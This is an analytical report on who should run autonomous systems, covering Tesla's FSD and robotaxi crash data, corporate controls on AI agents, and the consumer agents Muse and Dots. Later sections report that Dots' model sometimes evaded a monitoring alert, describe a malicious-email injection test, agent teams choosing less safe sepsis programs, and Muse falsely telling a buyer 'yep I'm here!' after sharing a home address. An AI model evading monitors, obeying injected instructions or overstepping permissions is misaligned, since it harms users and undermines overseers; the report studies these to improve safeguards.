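Tesla concedes that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and that people may choose to use FSD when the driving is easy. That choice alone could make FSD look much safer than manual driving. Suppose drivers crash once per million miles in easy conditions and five times in hard ones, and half of manual miles are in hard conditions. The manual rate is then three crashes per million miles. If 90 per cent of FSD miles are in easy conditions and FSD makes no difference to safety,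 the rate with FSD is 1.4, and FSD would appear to prevent 53 per cent of crashes.

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman wrote that "we can conclude nothing useful" from Tesla's November 2025 figures. The European studies deserve a milder judgment because they separate the types of road and state their limits. FSD with an attentive driver may well be safer than the same driver alone. But private owners are at the wheel in both of Tesla's groups, so even a perfect version of this comparison would measure the effect of the software and could not show whether a company would supervise the car better than its owner does.

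### Tesla's own robotaxis

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025. It was now an operator, with employees in or behind every car, and had to report crashes under the stricter rules. For almost a year it withheld all its crash descriptions as confidential business information, arguing that publishing them would harm it financially. Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility published theirs, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*.

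In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 crash descriptions, covering July 2025 to March 2026. Most of the crashes were minor, and a safety monitor was in the car each time. In eight, another road user ran into the Tesla, usually from behind while it was stopped or barely moving. A dog ran into one car. In six, the Tesla touched something fixed or parked, such as a metal chain, a trailer hitch or an electricity pole.

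The other two happened while an employee was driving the car remotely. In July 2025 the software failed to get the car moving, the safety monitor asked for help, and the remote driver drove the car over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026 a monitor again asked for help, and the remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. At other companies, remote staff usually advise the software but don't drive the car themselves, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

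These two crashes weaken the case for the operator-first view, because the company's own supervision caused them, and a family car has no remote driver to make such a mistake. The second crash happened six months after the first and in much the same way, so whatever Tesla learned from the first was not enough to prevent it. Other companies considering remote driving could not learn from either crash until May.

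Being an operator clearly did not make Tesla open. Its rivals had the same legal status and published their descriptions, as did other carmakers whose customers drive privately. The Office of Senator Markey describes Tesla as the only company that regularly withholds these details. Candour therefore seems to vary more between companies than between fleets and private cars. (The rivals were not perfect either. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions from 2021 to 2024, and a few in full.)

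Yet Tesla now discloses more about robotaxi crashes than about crashes involving private cars. It still publishes descriptions of robotaxi crashes. According to one from September 2026, which appears in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a car in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour and a rider reported seeking medical care. In November, Tesla was still withholding descriptions of fatal crashes involving private cars.

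Running a fleet may have had some influence after all. People could compare Tesla's robotaxis directly with Waymo's, and a company has reason to reassure the cities it wants to expand into. Tesla may also have noticed that the descriptions mostly made it look better. Electrek, a frequent critic of Tesla, concluded that the company's system was not at fault in most of the crashes and that the secrecy had hurt the company. Neither reason applies as strongly to private cars, where the crashes are more serious and Tesla can blame the driver.

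NHTSA could stop letting companies choose whether to disclose their descriptions of crashes. Its order lets them claim confidentiality only for the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the description of the crash. Tesla withheld all three for the fatal crashes in July. The information stays secret unless NHTSA's chief counsel rejects the claim. If NHTSA took the description off the list, the public would learn as much about a crash in a private Tesla as about one in a robotaxi.

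NHTSA has at least been quick to examine Tesla's fleet. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the agency began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, although the petitioner's evidence was three video links and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes.

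### What would isolate the effect of the operator

Waymo's robotaxis and private Teslas differ in almost everything that affects crashes, and Tesla's robotaxis differ from both.

| | Waymo's robotaxis | Private Teslas using FSD | Tesla's robotaxis, to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drives | Software, with remote advice | Software, under the owner's supervision | Software, or at times a remote employee |
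| Person in the car who can step in | None | The owner | A safety monitor |
| Where | City streets, in the published comparison | 63% highway in 2025 | Austin |
| Developer | Waymo | Tesla | Tesla |

The level of automation changes what a crash count measures. If FSD makes a mistake and the owner corrects it, no crash is recorded, but nobody in a driverless car can correct the same mistake. A private Tesla's crash record therefore reflects the driver and the software together. It could be good even if the software were poor, or bad because the software was good enough for the owner to stop paying attention.

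The difference between developers is just as hard to remove from the comparison. Waymo chose its own sensors, streets and pace of expansion. If it sold its cars to households, they might keep most of their safety advantage because it comes from the software, or they might lose it because owners put off repairs and drove with dirty sensors. Existing crash records can't separate the effect of the software from that of fleet operation.

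Comparing Tesla's robotaxis with its privately driven cars removes differences between developers, but Tesla's reporting requirements still differ between the two groups. If private owners had been supervising the 17 robotaxi trips, Tesla would probably have had to report only about three of the crashes: one that sent the monitor for medical care, and two involving a pedicab and a motor scooter. Even with the same reporting requirements, the robotaxis' crash count would mean little without their mileage on each type of road.

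A better comparison would use the same car model and software version on similar roads, with companies operating some of the cars and private owners operating the rest. Tesla may already have much of the data needed. Some companies presumably own Teslas, and some drivers, like the one in Upper Marlboro, carry passengers for money. But NHTSA does not treat commercial ride-hailing as a separate category in its reporting rules, and in 2026 it declined to reorganise them around such uses.

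For each group, researchers would need:

- miles driven each month, by type of road, time of day and weather, with the automation on and off
- crashes by one definition, with the 30-second window, checked against police or insurance records that the developer cannot edit
- the times when a person took over, and what the car was doing
- who owned the car, who maintained it, and whether anybody reviewed the driver's behaviour

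Even then, companies that buy such cars may choose more careful drivers. A developer could avoid this problem by offering thousands of owners a weekly review of their driving, like the coaching that truck carriers give, and providing it to a randomly chosen half of those who accept. The trial would test one part of what an operator does, with the car and the software held constant.

At 0.19 major collisions per million miles, each half of the trial would have to cover about 250 million miles to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the rate, or about 1.9 billion miles to detect a 20 per cent fall. Tesla's North American customers drove about 1.9 billion miles with FSD on its newest hardware in 2025. The smaller trial is therefore feasible, while the larger would take about two years of all those customers' driving at that pace. The fleet that Tesla's engineers test in Europe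 covered only 793,000 miles, without a collision that Tesla blames on FSD. At the customers' rate, about 0.15 major collisions would be expected over that distance, so this record does not show that a company's own drivers supervise the system better than its customers do.

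## How companies control the AI agents they deploy

AI agents have no equivalent of the federal crash records, and companies rarely publish how many tasks their agents perform or how often they fail. Most of what outsiders know comes from written procedures, surveys sponsored by companies that sell ways to control agents, and a few experiments and incidents. The procedures show what a careful operator would do, and the surveys suggest that many companies do only part of it.

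### One agent, from approval to retirement

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. The shop receives about 1,000 requests a day, averaging $40 each. The agent reads each message, checks the order and decides whether to pay.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, contains a form called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which the shop could complete before the agent handles any money. The form records what an agent may do in one workflow, who is responsible for it, and what evidence justified the decision. If the shop also wanted the agent to order stock, it would need a second profile.

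The shop first has to decide how much scrutiny the agent needs. Rafael Cavalcanti, chief data officer at the Brazilian bank Bradesco, built a decision tree for this. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) lists its three questions: whether a project uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a human must stay involved. The answers together determine the project's risk level and controls. The refund agent uses personal data and runs live, so it would presumably get a high rating. A tree like this takes little effort to use and treats similar projects alike, but these questions don't cover how much money an agent can move or whether anyone can reverse its actions, which matter more for refunds. Cavalcanti described the method in interviews for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sells AI services. The account does not include results.

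The table applies the Forum's main steps to the refund agent. The amounts are illustrative.

| Step | What the shop does | Failure it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Makes the head of customer service answerable for the agent | Everyone assumes that somebody else is watching it |
| Own identity | Gives the agent its own login | Nobody can tell the agent's refunds from an employee's |
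| Least permissions | Lets it read orders and return money to the original card, and nothing else | A fraudster persuades it to pay a different account |
| Spending limit | Caps its refunds at $60,000 a day | A fault repeats thousands of times before anyone looks |
| Human approval | Has an employee decide on refunds above $200 | The agent makes one expensive mistake |
| Action log | Records each request, decision, amount and approver | Nobody can find the cause of a mistake or the customers it affected |
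| Alert | Messages an employee on call if hourly refunds double | The agent's behaviour changes suddenly |
| Shutdown | Lets that employee block its payments at once | The fault continues while staff look for the cause |
| Review and retirement | Checks the agent again after any major change, and deletes its login when it retires | An old approval covers a changed system, or an abandoned agent keeps its access |

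The Forum also wants a second named person, the risk owner, to accept the risk before launch and approve any later increase in the agent's powers. This seems wise because the head of customer service benefits from fast refunds and may be too willing to raise the limits.

Agents need their own identities because many of them run under the account of whoever created them. A healthcare specialist described the danger to Elsayed and Jones. An employee who is allowed to see patients' records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who is not. The colleague can then read the records by asking the agent. Under the Forum's rule for chains of agents, when one agent calls another, the second may do only what both have permission to do. If a company also applied this rule to people who call agents, the agent would have to refuse the colleague's request.

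The daily spending limit and the approval threshold catch different mistakes. If a fault made the agent pay $199 on every request, no refund would reach the $200 approval threshold, but the daily limit would stop the agent after about 300 payments. A customer who persuaded the agent to pay $900 as five refunds of $180 would get past both controls, so the shop also needs a limit per order.

A lower threshold catches more mistakes but takes more staff time. If 5 per cent of requests exceed $200 and each takes an employee three minutes, the reviews take two and a half hours a day. If 30 per cent exceed $50, a $50 threshold would require 15 hours of reviews a day, or about two full-time employees. The World Economic Forum warns that people who approve many similar requests grow tired and start to accept whatever the agent recommends. It suggests rotating the reviewers and testing them on cases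 with known answers. If the shop added ten bad refund requests to the queue and the reviewers approved six, it would know that they were missing more than half of such mistakes.

An instruction telling the agent never to pay more than $200 is not a reliable limit, because the agent may misread it or a customer may persuade the agent to ignore it. AWS advises companies to set limits outside the agent, as Markovic reports. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent framework for evaluating companies' agents, gives the example of a $75,000 payment, which an agent may prepare but the company's systems must not send until someone with the authority has approved it. Sure adds that logs can prove what happened without proving that a limit held. For example, a company could have a complete record of a payment that should have been blocked.

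Alerts catch sudden changes but can miss a small, steady error. If the agent wrongly pays one request in 100, it wastes about $400 a day, which is too little to stand out in the daily total. Customers who receive money they weren't owed are unlikely to complain. An employee who checked 50 random decisions a day would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding such an error on a given day and a 97 per cent chance within a week.

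Shutting the agent down also requires staff to take over its work. The Forum wants companies to test, before launch, that they can pause an agent, withdraw its access and return the work to people. At three minutes each, 1,000 requests a day would take staff 50 hours. If the shop had dismissed its refund team, stopping the agent would leave customers waiting, and a manager might hesitate to do that over a suspected fault.

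The Forum advises companies to start with work in which mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and to extend an agent's powers only when its record justifies it. The Forum based this advice on workshops and interviews with practitioners, and did not compare failure rates between companies that follow the steps and those that don't. Most of the steps resemble long-standing controls on employees who handle money, which is a reason to expect them to help. But an agent has no job or reputation to lose, as an employee who steals does, so a company has to rely more on limits that the agent cannot get around.

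### How many companies follow these steps

Surveys suggest that most companies using agents lack at least some of these controls. Three large surveys from 2026 covered different topics. Deloitte asked about governance in general. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, asked whether agents had exceeded their intended scope (Mascellino, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 2026). The Harris Poll asked chief information officers (CIOs) about agents that broke company policy (The News International, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue*, 2026).

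| Survey | Sponsor | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Deloitte, a consultancy that advises on AI | 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes | Whether the organisation has a mature way of governing agents | 21% said yes |
| EMA | Cequence Security, a security company | 202 technology and security leaders at large organisations | Whether an agent had acted outside its intended scope | 65% said yes; 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation |
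| Harris Poll | Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI | 685 CIOs in eight countries | Whether an agent had broken company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers | 53% in the UK and 31% overall said yes |

None of these surveys compares companies with consumers, so they can't show whether agents are safer when companies use them. All three sponsors sell help with the problem they asked about.

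Deloitte's definition of mature governance includes clear rules on which decisions need human approval, monitoring of agents as they work, and a full record of their actions. Leaders judged their own organisations, and some may have applied a stricter standard than others. The figure is still worrying, because 74 per cent of respondents expected their companies to be using agents at least moderately by 2027.

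The other two surveys are harder to interpret, because a company can report only the failures it notices. Suppose agents at two companies each exceed their scope ten times a year. The first company notices half of these cases, so it has a 99.9 per cent chance of noticing at least one. The second notices one in 20, so its chance is 40 per cent. The more careful company would usually look worse in a survey. A company with thousands of agents is also more likely to have seen a failure than a company with three, even if its agents fail less often per task.

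The British result rests on a small group. An earlier Harris Poll for Dataiku included only 75 British executives out of 600, according to Digitalisation World's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control*. If the newer survey had a similar share, chance alone could move the 53 per cent by about 11 points either way, which would not explain the whole gap between Britain and the overall figure. British companies may have more trouble with agents, write stricter policies, or be better at noticing when an agent breaks them. The last explanation has little support in the same survey, where only 49 per cent of British CIOs could produce a record of what an agent had done, and 68 per cent thought detecting a malicious one would take more than a day.

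Other vendors' surveys produced different figures within weeks. ServiceNow, a business software company, found that 88 per cent of British firms had suffered an "agentic security incident" in the past year (Kelly, 2026, *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*). DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports a survey by Gravitee, another software company. The word "incident" can cover anything from a blocked request to a stolen database, so these percentages are a poor measure of how much harm agents do.

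The most useful results in the EMA survey concern what companies have in place, since those questions are more specific and don't depend on noticing a failure. Mascellino reports that 94 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 32.7 per cent gave agents the least access that would do the job. It is therefore likely that many of the confident respondents were wrong. The survey also covered several other steps in the refund example:

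- Own identity: 54.5 per cent required every agent to have a unique identity and enforced the rule. Another 32.2 per cent had the rule but did not enforce it consistently.
- Permission to act: 34.2 per cent checked whether an agent had authority at the moment it acted. Others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or access that the agent had inherited.
- Log: just over 46 per cent could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days.
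- Shutdown: 32.2 per cent could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automatic means, while 54.5 per cent needed hours and manual work.
- Retirement: companies had paused indefinitely or abandoned about 30 per cent of their pilot projects, and many of those agents kept their logins and access to live systems.

Only seven of the 202 organisations usually learned first from a customer or partner that an agent had acted outside its scope. This might mean that companies catch most problems themselves, that customers seldom see what an agent does inside a company, or that those who gain from an agent's mistakes don't report them.

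Executives seem to want stronger controls than they have. In Elsayed and Jones's survey of 370 executives, 80.2 per cent rated safeguards that automatically block an agent from breaking policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1 per cent said the same of records that trace what an agent did and why. A survey of 3,600 decision-makers, described in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), found a similar demand for better controls. More than half of those respondents said that their AI could act on its own.

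### Agents that the company doesn't know about

A company can apply these steps only to agents it knows about. In the EMA survey, 47 per cent of respondents had no reliable list of their agents. A company can search its own systems for agents that employees build with the tools it provides, but it has much less to find when an employee uses a personal AI account for work.

Slow approval encourages teams to use AI without permission. AWS spoke to 154 executives at 128 organisations, some of which still put AI projects through reviews designed for six-month IT programmes. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. The AWS report, which Markovic quotes, describes policy in such cases as "pushing it underground".

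Nobody seems to have a good measure of how much unapproved use there is. In a Dataiku survey of more than 100 senior British data leaders, half believed that over half of their workforce used generative AI tools without authorisation (Digitalisation World, *Britain's AI ambitions hindered by internal confessions*). *UK firms struggle with shadow AI & weak data controls* (IT Brief UK, 2026) adds that the leaders' concerns included employees' use of consumer tools. The survey answers are managers' guesses about behaviour that employees have reason to hide, and they cover chatbots that only write text as well as agents. *UK firms race ahead on AI, but controls lag behind* (Mitchell, 2026) reports similar worries from a survey of 2,400 executives and employees by Writer, which sells AI to businesses.

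When employees use AI agents without approval, the distinction between deployment through operators and deployment to consumers weakens. An employee who lets a personal agent answer customers' emails is, in practice, a consumer with access to the company's data. The company has no log of what the agent does and cannot switch it off, but it may still be responsible for the result because the customer dealt with the company.

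The Forum's approach is more practical than a ban, which would be hard to enforce. It lets employees experiment, but requires a full profile once an agent connects to company systems, spreads across teams or does anything with serious consequences. The shop could let anyone use an approved agent to draft replies to customers, and review it only when somebody wants it to issue refunds. This works only if the review is quick, since employees with a useful prototype will otherwise be tempted to skip the review.

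### Teams of agents

As companies give agents more work, they may divide it among several. In the refund example, one agent could read the complaint, another could check the order and a third could issue the payment. Each might do its part correctly while none of them detects that the shop is refunding goods it never sold.

The best evidence on this problem is an experiment in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same task to a single agent and to a team in which one manager agent divided the work among eight coder agents. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the coders could not message one another. The researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

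In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case of sepsis was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost target. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the safety target, brings the average cost to $1,445.

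Teams of agents usually made the less safe choice. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the experiment, programs written by a team detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than those written by a single agent. In a test with 28 sepsis patients, that means about 16 more missed cases. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1.

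On a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't assume that a team of agents will be safe just because a single agent running on the same model was, or the team did well on a different task.

Averaged over the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. The researchers attribute this gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was harming patients, and to try to fix it when they did. Among runs in which the agents had tested, discovered and fixed problems to the same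 extent, the difference was 4 points, which could be chance.

That calculation suggests a cause but can't prove it. Teams that had already decided to save money might have tested less for that reason. Another Claude model assessed from the transcripts whether the agents had tested and fixed their work. It had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its assessments. On the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

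The attempts to close the gap are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed one thing at a time:

- Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system.
- A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with two of the models, but was unreliable overall.
- Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anybody's code, raised the average sepsis score by 26 points. It worked well with three models and unevenly with the other two.
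- A safety document that the manager wrote before dividing the work raised the score by 15 points.
- The lead and the document together raised it by 32 points and were the most reliable remedy on both tasks, although they closed only part of the recommender gap with Opus 4.6.

The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, tested only Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents may behave differently. The experiment supports naming one agent to check the whole job, but it had no human supervisor, so it does not show that naming a human owner has the same effect.

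The most important result for companies is the failure of peer review. In this experiment, eight reviewers who each checked one part were no substitute for one agent responsible for the whole, so adding a second agent to check the first may not make a company safer. The shop should therefore test the entire refund process, from complaint to payment, as well as each agent in it. The World Economic Forum also advises companies not to rely on AI alone to guard any critical limit.

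### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the company's account. In June an employee on its digital wallet team downloaded a tampered tool, and Binance replaced the employee's computer and changed the passwords. In September a second engineer downloaded malicious code while interviewing for a job that didn't exist. On 20 October the attacker used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

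Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the AI tool the only new element of the Binance hack. The rest of the attack relied on familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, reused passwords and an overly broad permission. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says security experts have long asked what hackers could do with AI, but have rarely asked what hackers could do with the AI their victims already use.

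Segal is probably right about the novelty, but the tool's importance is easy to exaggerate, because the attacker already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached the other two without AI. The case does show why an agent's permissions matter even if the agent never makes a mistake. An intruder who takes over an employee's account can give orders to any agent that obeys that employee. If the refund agent could pay any bank account, an intruder who got into one careless employee's laptop could steal the shop's whole refund budget.

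Binance's wealth helped it a great deal after the theft. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, reports that Binance halted withdrawals and that three other cryptocurrency companies quickly froze about $2.5 billion of the stolen money. Binance resumed withdrawals of the main currencies within two days and promised to cover the remaining loss, which Roberts put at about $3.8 billion. An individual who lost a digital wallet could hardly have persuaded rival companies to act so quickly, and would have had no reserves.

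That wealth did not prevent the theft, even though Roberts describes cryptocurrency companies as typically excellent at security. Binance knew in June that someone had compromised a member of its wallet team, but the attacks continued for four months. The hackers also locked out its security staff and destroyed some of the logs that could have shown how they got in. A company that wants to learn from a failure should therefore keep a copy of its agents' logs that neither the agents nor anyone using an ordinary employee's account can alter.

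Segal points to another obstacle to learning. An engineer who suspects that a job interview was fake can report it only by admitting to looking for another job. Segal does not claim that this happened at Binance, but the same incentive to stay silent exists at any company. Employers could reduce it by promising in advance not to punish people who report such mistakes.

### What size and money provide

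A large company can afford reviewers, a security team that works at night and enough reserves to repay its customers. It also has people whose job is to raise objections. In a survey of 200 North American business leaders for Caylent, which helps other organisations adopt AI, 54.5 per cent named security teams as the main internal obstacle to using agents, and 48 per cent named compliance and risk teams, according to RCPmag's *Enterprise AI Agents Move Into Production, Putting Guardrails in the Spotlight*. Caylent has an interest in removing such obstacles, but these teams may be one of the main safety advantages a large organisation has over a consumer, who has nobody to question a decision to give an agent access to a bank account.

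The same survey suggests that business leaders want to keep people involved when something breaks. The largest group, 30.5 per cent, wanted an agent only to alert a human, who would fix the problem. Only 8.5 per cent wanted it to handle the whole incident and have people review it afterwards. These are preferences, and companies that want humans to make the decisions may not have enough staff to do so.

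Large companies also have problems that small businesses don't. The owner of a five-person shop with one agent knows who set it up and can switch it off without consulting a register. A bank with thousands of agents may not know which of them still have access to its payment system. The bank also has more employees who might use a personal agent without permission, has more reason to divide work among teams of agents, and is a more attractive target for thieves.

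Some of the most useful controls cost little. A payment company could offer every shop it serves software settings that allow refunds only to the original card, cap the daily total and block payments above a threshold.

A regulator or insurer could learn more about a company's control of its agents from a drill than from a questionnaire. It could pick an agent at random, ask who owns it, have the company submit a harmless test transaction that breaks one of the agent's limits, and time how long staff take to notice and shut it down. If a few hundred companies of different sizes took part, the results would show whether larger ones respond faster.

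## How consumers take up AI agents, and who sees the failures

Personal AI agents reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, and a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). OpenAI launched its own agents, Dots, three weeks after Muse for customers who paid $100 a month. On 2 December, it opened them to $20 subscribers and extended them to Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

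About 2.5 million people use the agent each day, so the public will probably run into a rare fault long before a bank does. But Meta may learn of the fault only if somebody recognises and reports it.

OpenAI described its $100 subscribers as "really eager early adopters" and worked with them for nine weeks to make Dots more reliable. But the subscribers qualified by paying more, and nobody had to check whether they kept records or could pay for harm. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because Dots use a lot of computing power and it needed to make them cheaper to run.

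OpenAI's own staff were closer to an institutional early adopter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of one safeguard on 5,000 requests from employees' Dots, and says that the company based its monitoring of customers' agents on a system it already used internally. Consumers benefited from an organisation's experience in this case, but the organisation was the developer, which could build what it learned into the product.

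Muse and Dots run on cloud computers with their own browsers and keep working when the user is away. Depending on which accounts the user connects, they can read and send email, book travel and buy things. Muse can also negotiate a price, and a Dot can hand part of a job to other agents. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, notes that these agents can use people's logins and calendars, and that some report phone notifications. People use Muse most often for shopping, and the average purchase is over $200.

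### What replaces an employer's controls

A Muse user has no security team or risk owner, so most of the controls have to come with the product. Suppose someone asks Muse to buy a birthday present. The user has already chosen which accounts Muse can reach and whether it can send email or only read it. When Muse tries to place the order, a separate agent called Sentinel allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. If the user approves the purchase, a payment service creates a single-use card number, so the shop never receives the real one. Muse then adds the purchase to a log the user can read.

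Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) states that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Sentinel runs on the same machine as Muse, but Meta keeps the two apart so that Muse cannot interfere with it. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period.

As Meta describes it, Muse gives users some controls that many large organisations lack. Only about a third of the organisations in the EMA survey checked an agent's authority at the moment it acted, and almost half could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over 30 days. The comparison is imperfect because the survey covered what companies do in practice, while Meta was describing its own product on launch day.

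OpenAI uses similar layers. Dots follow a confirmation policy that defines when they should ask the user. A second AI model reviews certain risky actions and can block them. OpenAI also monitors Dots centrally, and the most serious alerts page its security team.

In one of the tests OpenAI published for Dots, it hid 16,600 malicious emails among ordinary ones, and none led a Dot to do what the attacker wanted. Human testers did find weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI then changed the confirmation policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested.

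Because OpenAI sets that policy for all Dots, one correction can protect every user. This is probably the greatest advantage of a consumer agent that its developer runs. An online shop that sets its own agent's permissions has to make its own corrections, and may never hear that another shop needed the same one. But a bad update from OpenAI can also reach every user.

Central monitoring is less certain to work. When OpenAI tested whether the model behind Dots could evade its monitors, the model sometimes avoided triggering the alert that pages the security team. A more sensitive monitor with access to the model's whole record, including its written reasoning, missed almost nothing.

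OpenAI also found a weakness that may be hard to remove from a personal agent. It gave Dots series of related tasks in which the agent's authority often changed without the user saying so. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6 per cent of the seven-task series and 19.7 per cent of the twelve-task series. If the tasks were independent, this would imply violations in about 1.3 per cent of tasks in the shorter series and 1.8 per cent in the longer ones. None of the violations was severe, and OpenAI thinks a reasonable user might not strongly object to them.

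Companies can reduce this risk by separating tasks, for example by approving an agent for only one workflow at a time. A personal agent is useful largely because it carries information from one task to another. It can remember a friend's allergy from one conversation and use it when planning a dinner, but the same memory can put private information into a message to a stranger.

### Approving without reading

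Confirmation prompts protect only the users who read them. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start to approve by reflex. Muse therefore prompts users before sensitive actions and lets lower-risk ones proceed if the user has already authorised them. The World Economic Forum has the same concern about employees whose job is to approve requests.

It is unclear how often consumers approve agents' actions without reading the prompts. Neither Meta's launch statement nor OpenAI's account of Dots gives a figure, and the case for fewer prompts depends on it. Suppose an agent asks for approval of 20 actions a day, and its user reads one prompt in five and refuses every bad action they read about. The user will prevent a fifth of the harm. If the agent asks only about the four most sensitive actions, and the user reads nine prompts in ten, the user will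 prevent 90 per cent of the harm from those four actions and none from the other 16. Asking less often is then safer only if the four actions account for more than about 22 per cent of the harm.

A developer could measure the habit by showing volunteers occasional test prompts, such as a purchase from a shop they have never mentioned, and counting how many approve. Someone other than the developer should probably check the result, because the developer may profit from careless approvals. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so it will earn money even when users approve purchases carelessly, though many returns would hurt it too.

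Osmonbekov reports that Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes Muse's payments, to raise credit limits in the first week. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said this was because people were buying more than expected, and did not cite Muse's safety record. He did not say how large the increase was, and it is unclear whether the limits applied to each user or to Muse as a whole.

### The keyboard sale

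In late September, a Toronto technology reviewer named Matt Robb let Meta's AI agent, Muse, handle messages about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. When a buyer called Usman asked if it was available, Muse agreed on a price and sent him Robb's home address. Several hours later, Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside. Muse replied, "yep I'm here!" Robb was away and knew nothing about the sale, and Usman gave up after 20 minutes. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) takes this account from a report in the Guardian.

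Robb had entered his address as the pickup location but said he had never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. A standing permission to answer Marketplace messages let Muse arrange the visit without asking him again, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Meta investigated. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted within them. OpenAI's reviewing model also did somewhat worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised, so this difficulty is not limited to Meta.

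A reviewer at Meta who looked only at the log might have seen nothing wrong. Muse had agreed on a price and told the buyer where to go, as a seller normally would. The reviewer would have needed to know where Robb was to recognise the false statement. Usman knew that the sale had failed, but he thought he was dealing with Robb, so he had no reason to report a faulty agent. Robb did not write to Usman himself until 24 hours after the visit.

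Robb later told Muse to stop sharing his address and asked friends to test it. Muse sent the address again, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*. Instructions were an unreliable safeguard here, as they would be for a shop's refund agent. Meta could instead have Sentinel prompt the user for approval before Muse sends a home address to a stranger, which would protect everyone with an account.

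Robb was unusually likely to be heard because he reviews technology for a living. His screenshots reached the Guardian, and someone from Meta spoke to him. The people whose losses to personal agents became widely known in 2026 include a venture capitalist, a law professor and a Meta employee. Millions of other users don't have that kind of audience, so a developer that learns of failures from the news will miss most of the failures those users experience.

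### Company, developer or user

The table compares a company's agent with a personal agent that a developer runs, such as Muse, and with one that people install themselves.

| | Company's agent | Personal agent run by its developer | Agent the user installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets permissions | The company | The developer sets the defaults; the user connects accounts and can narrow access | The user |
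| Who sees the log | The company, if it keeps one; vendors see part | The user and, usually, the developer | The user |
| Who can tell that an outcome was wrong | Staff who use the result, and sometimes customers | The user, or a stranger such as Usman | The user, or a stranger |
| Who bears the loss | The company, unless it passes the loss on | The user, apart from what purchase protection covers | The user |

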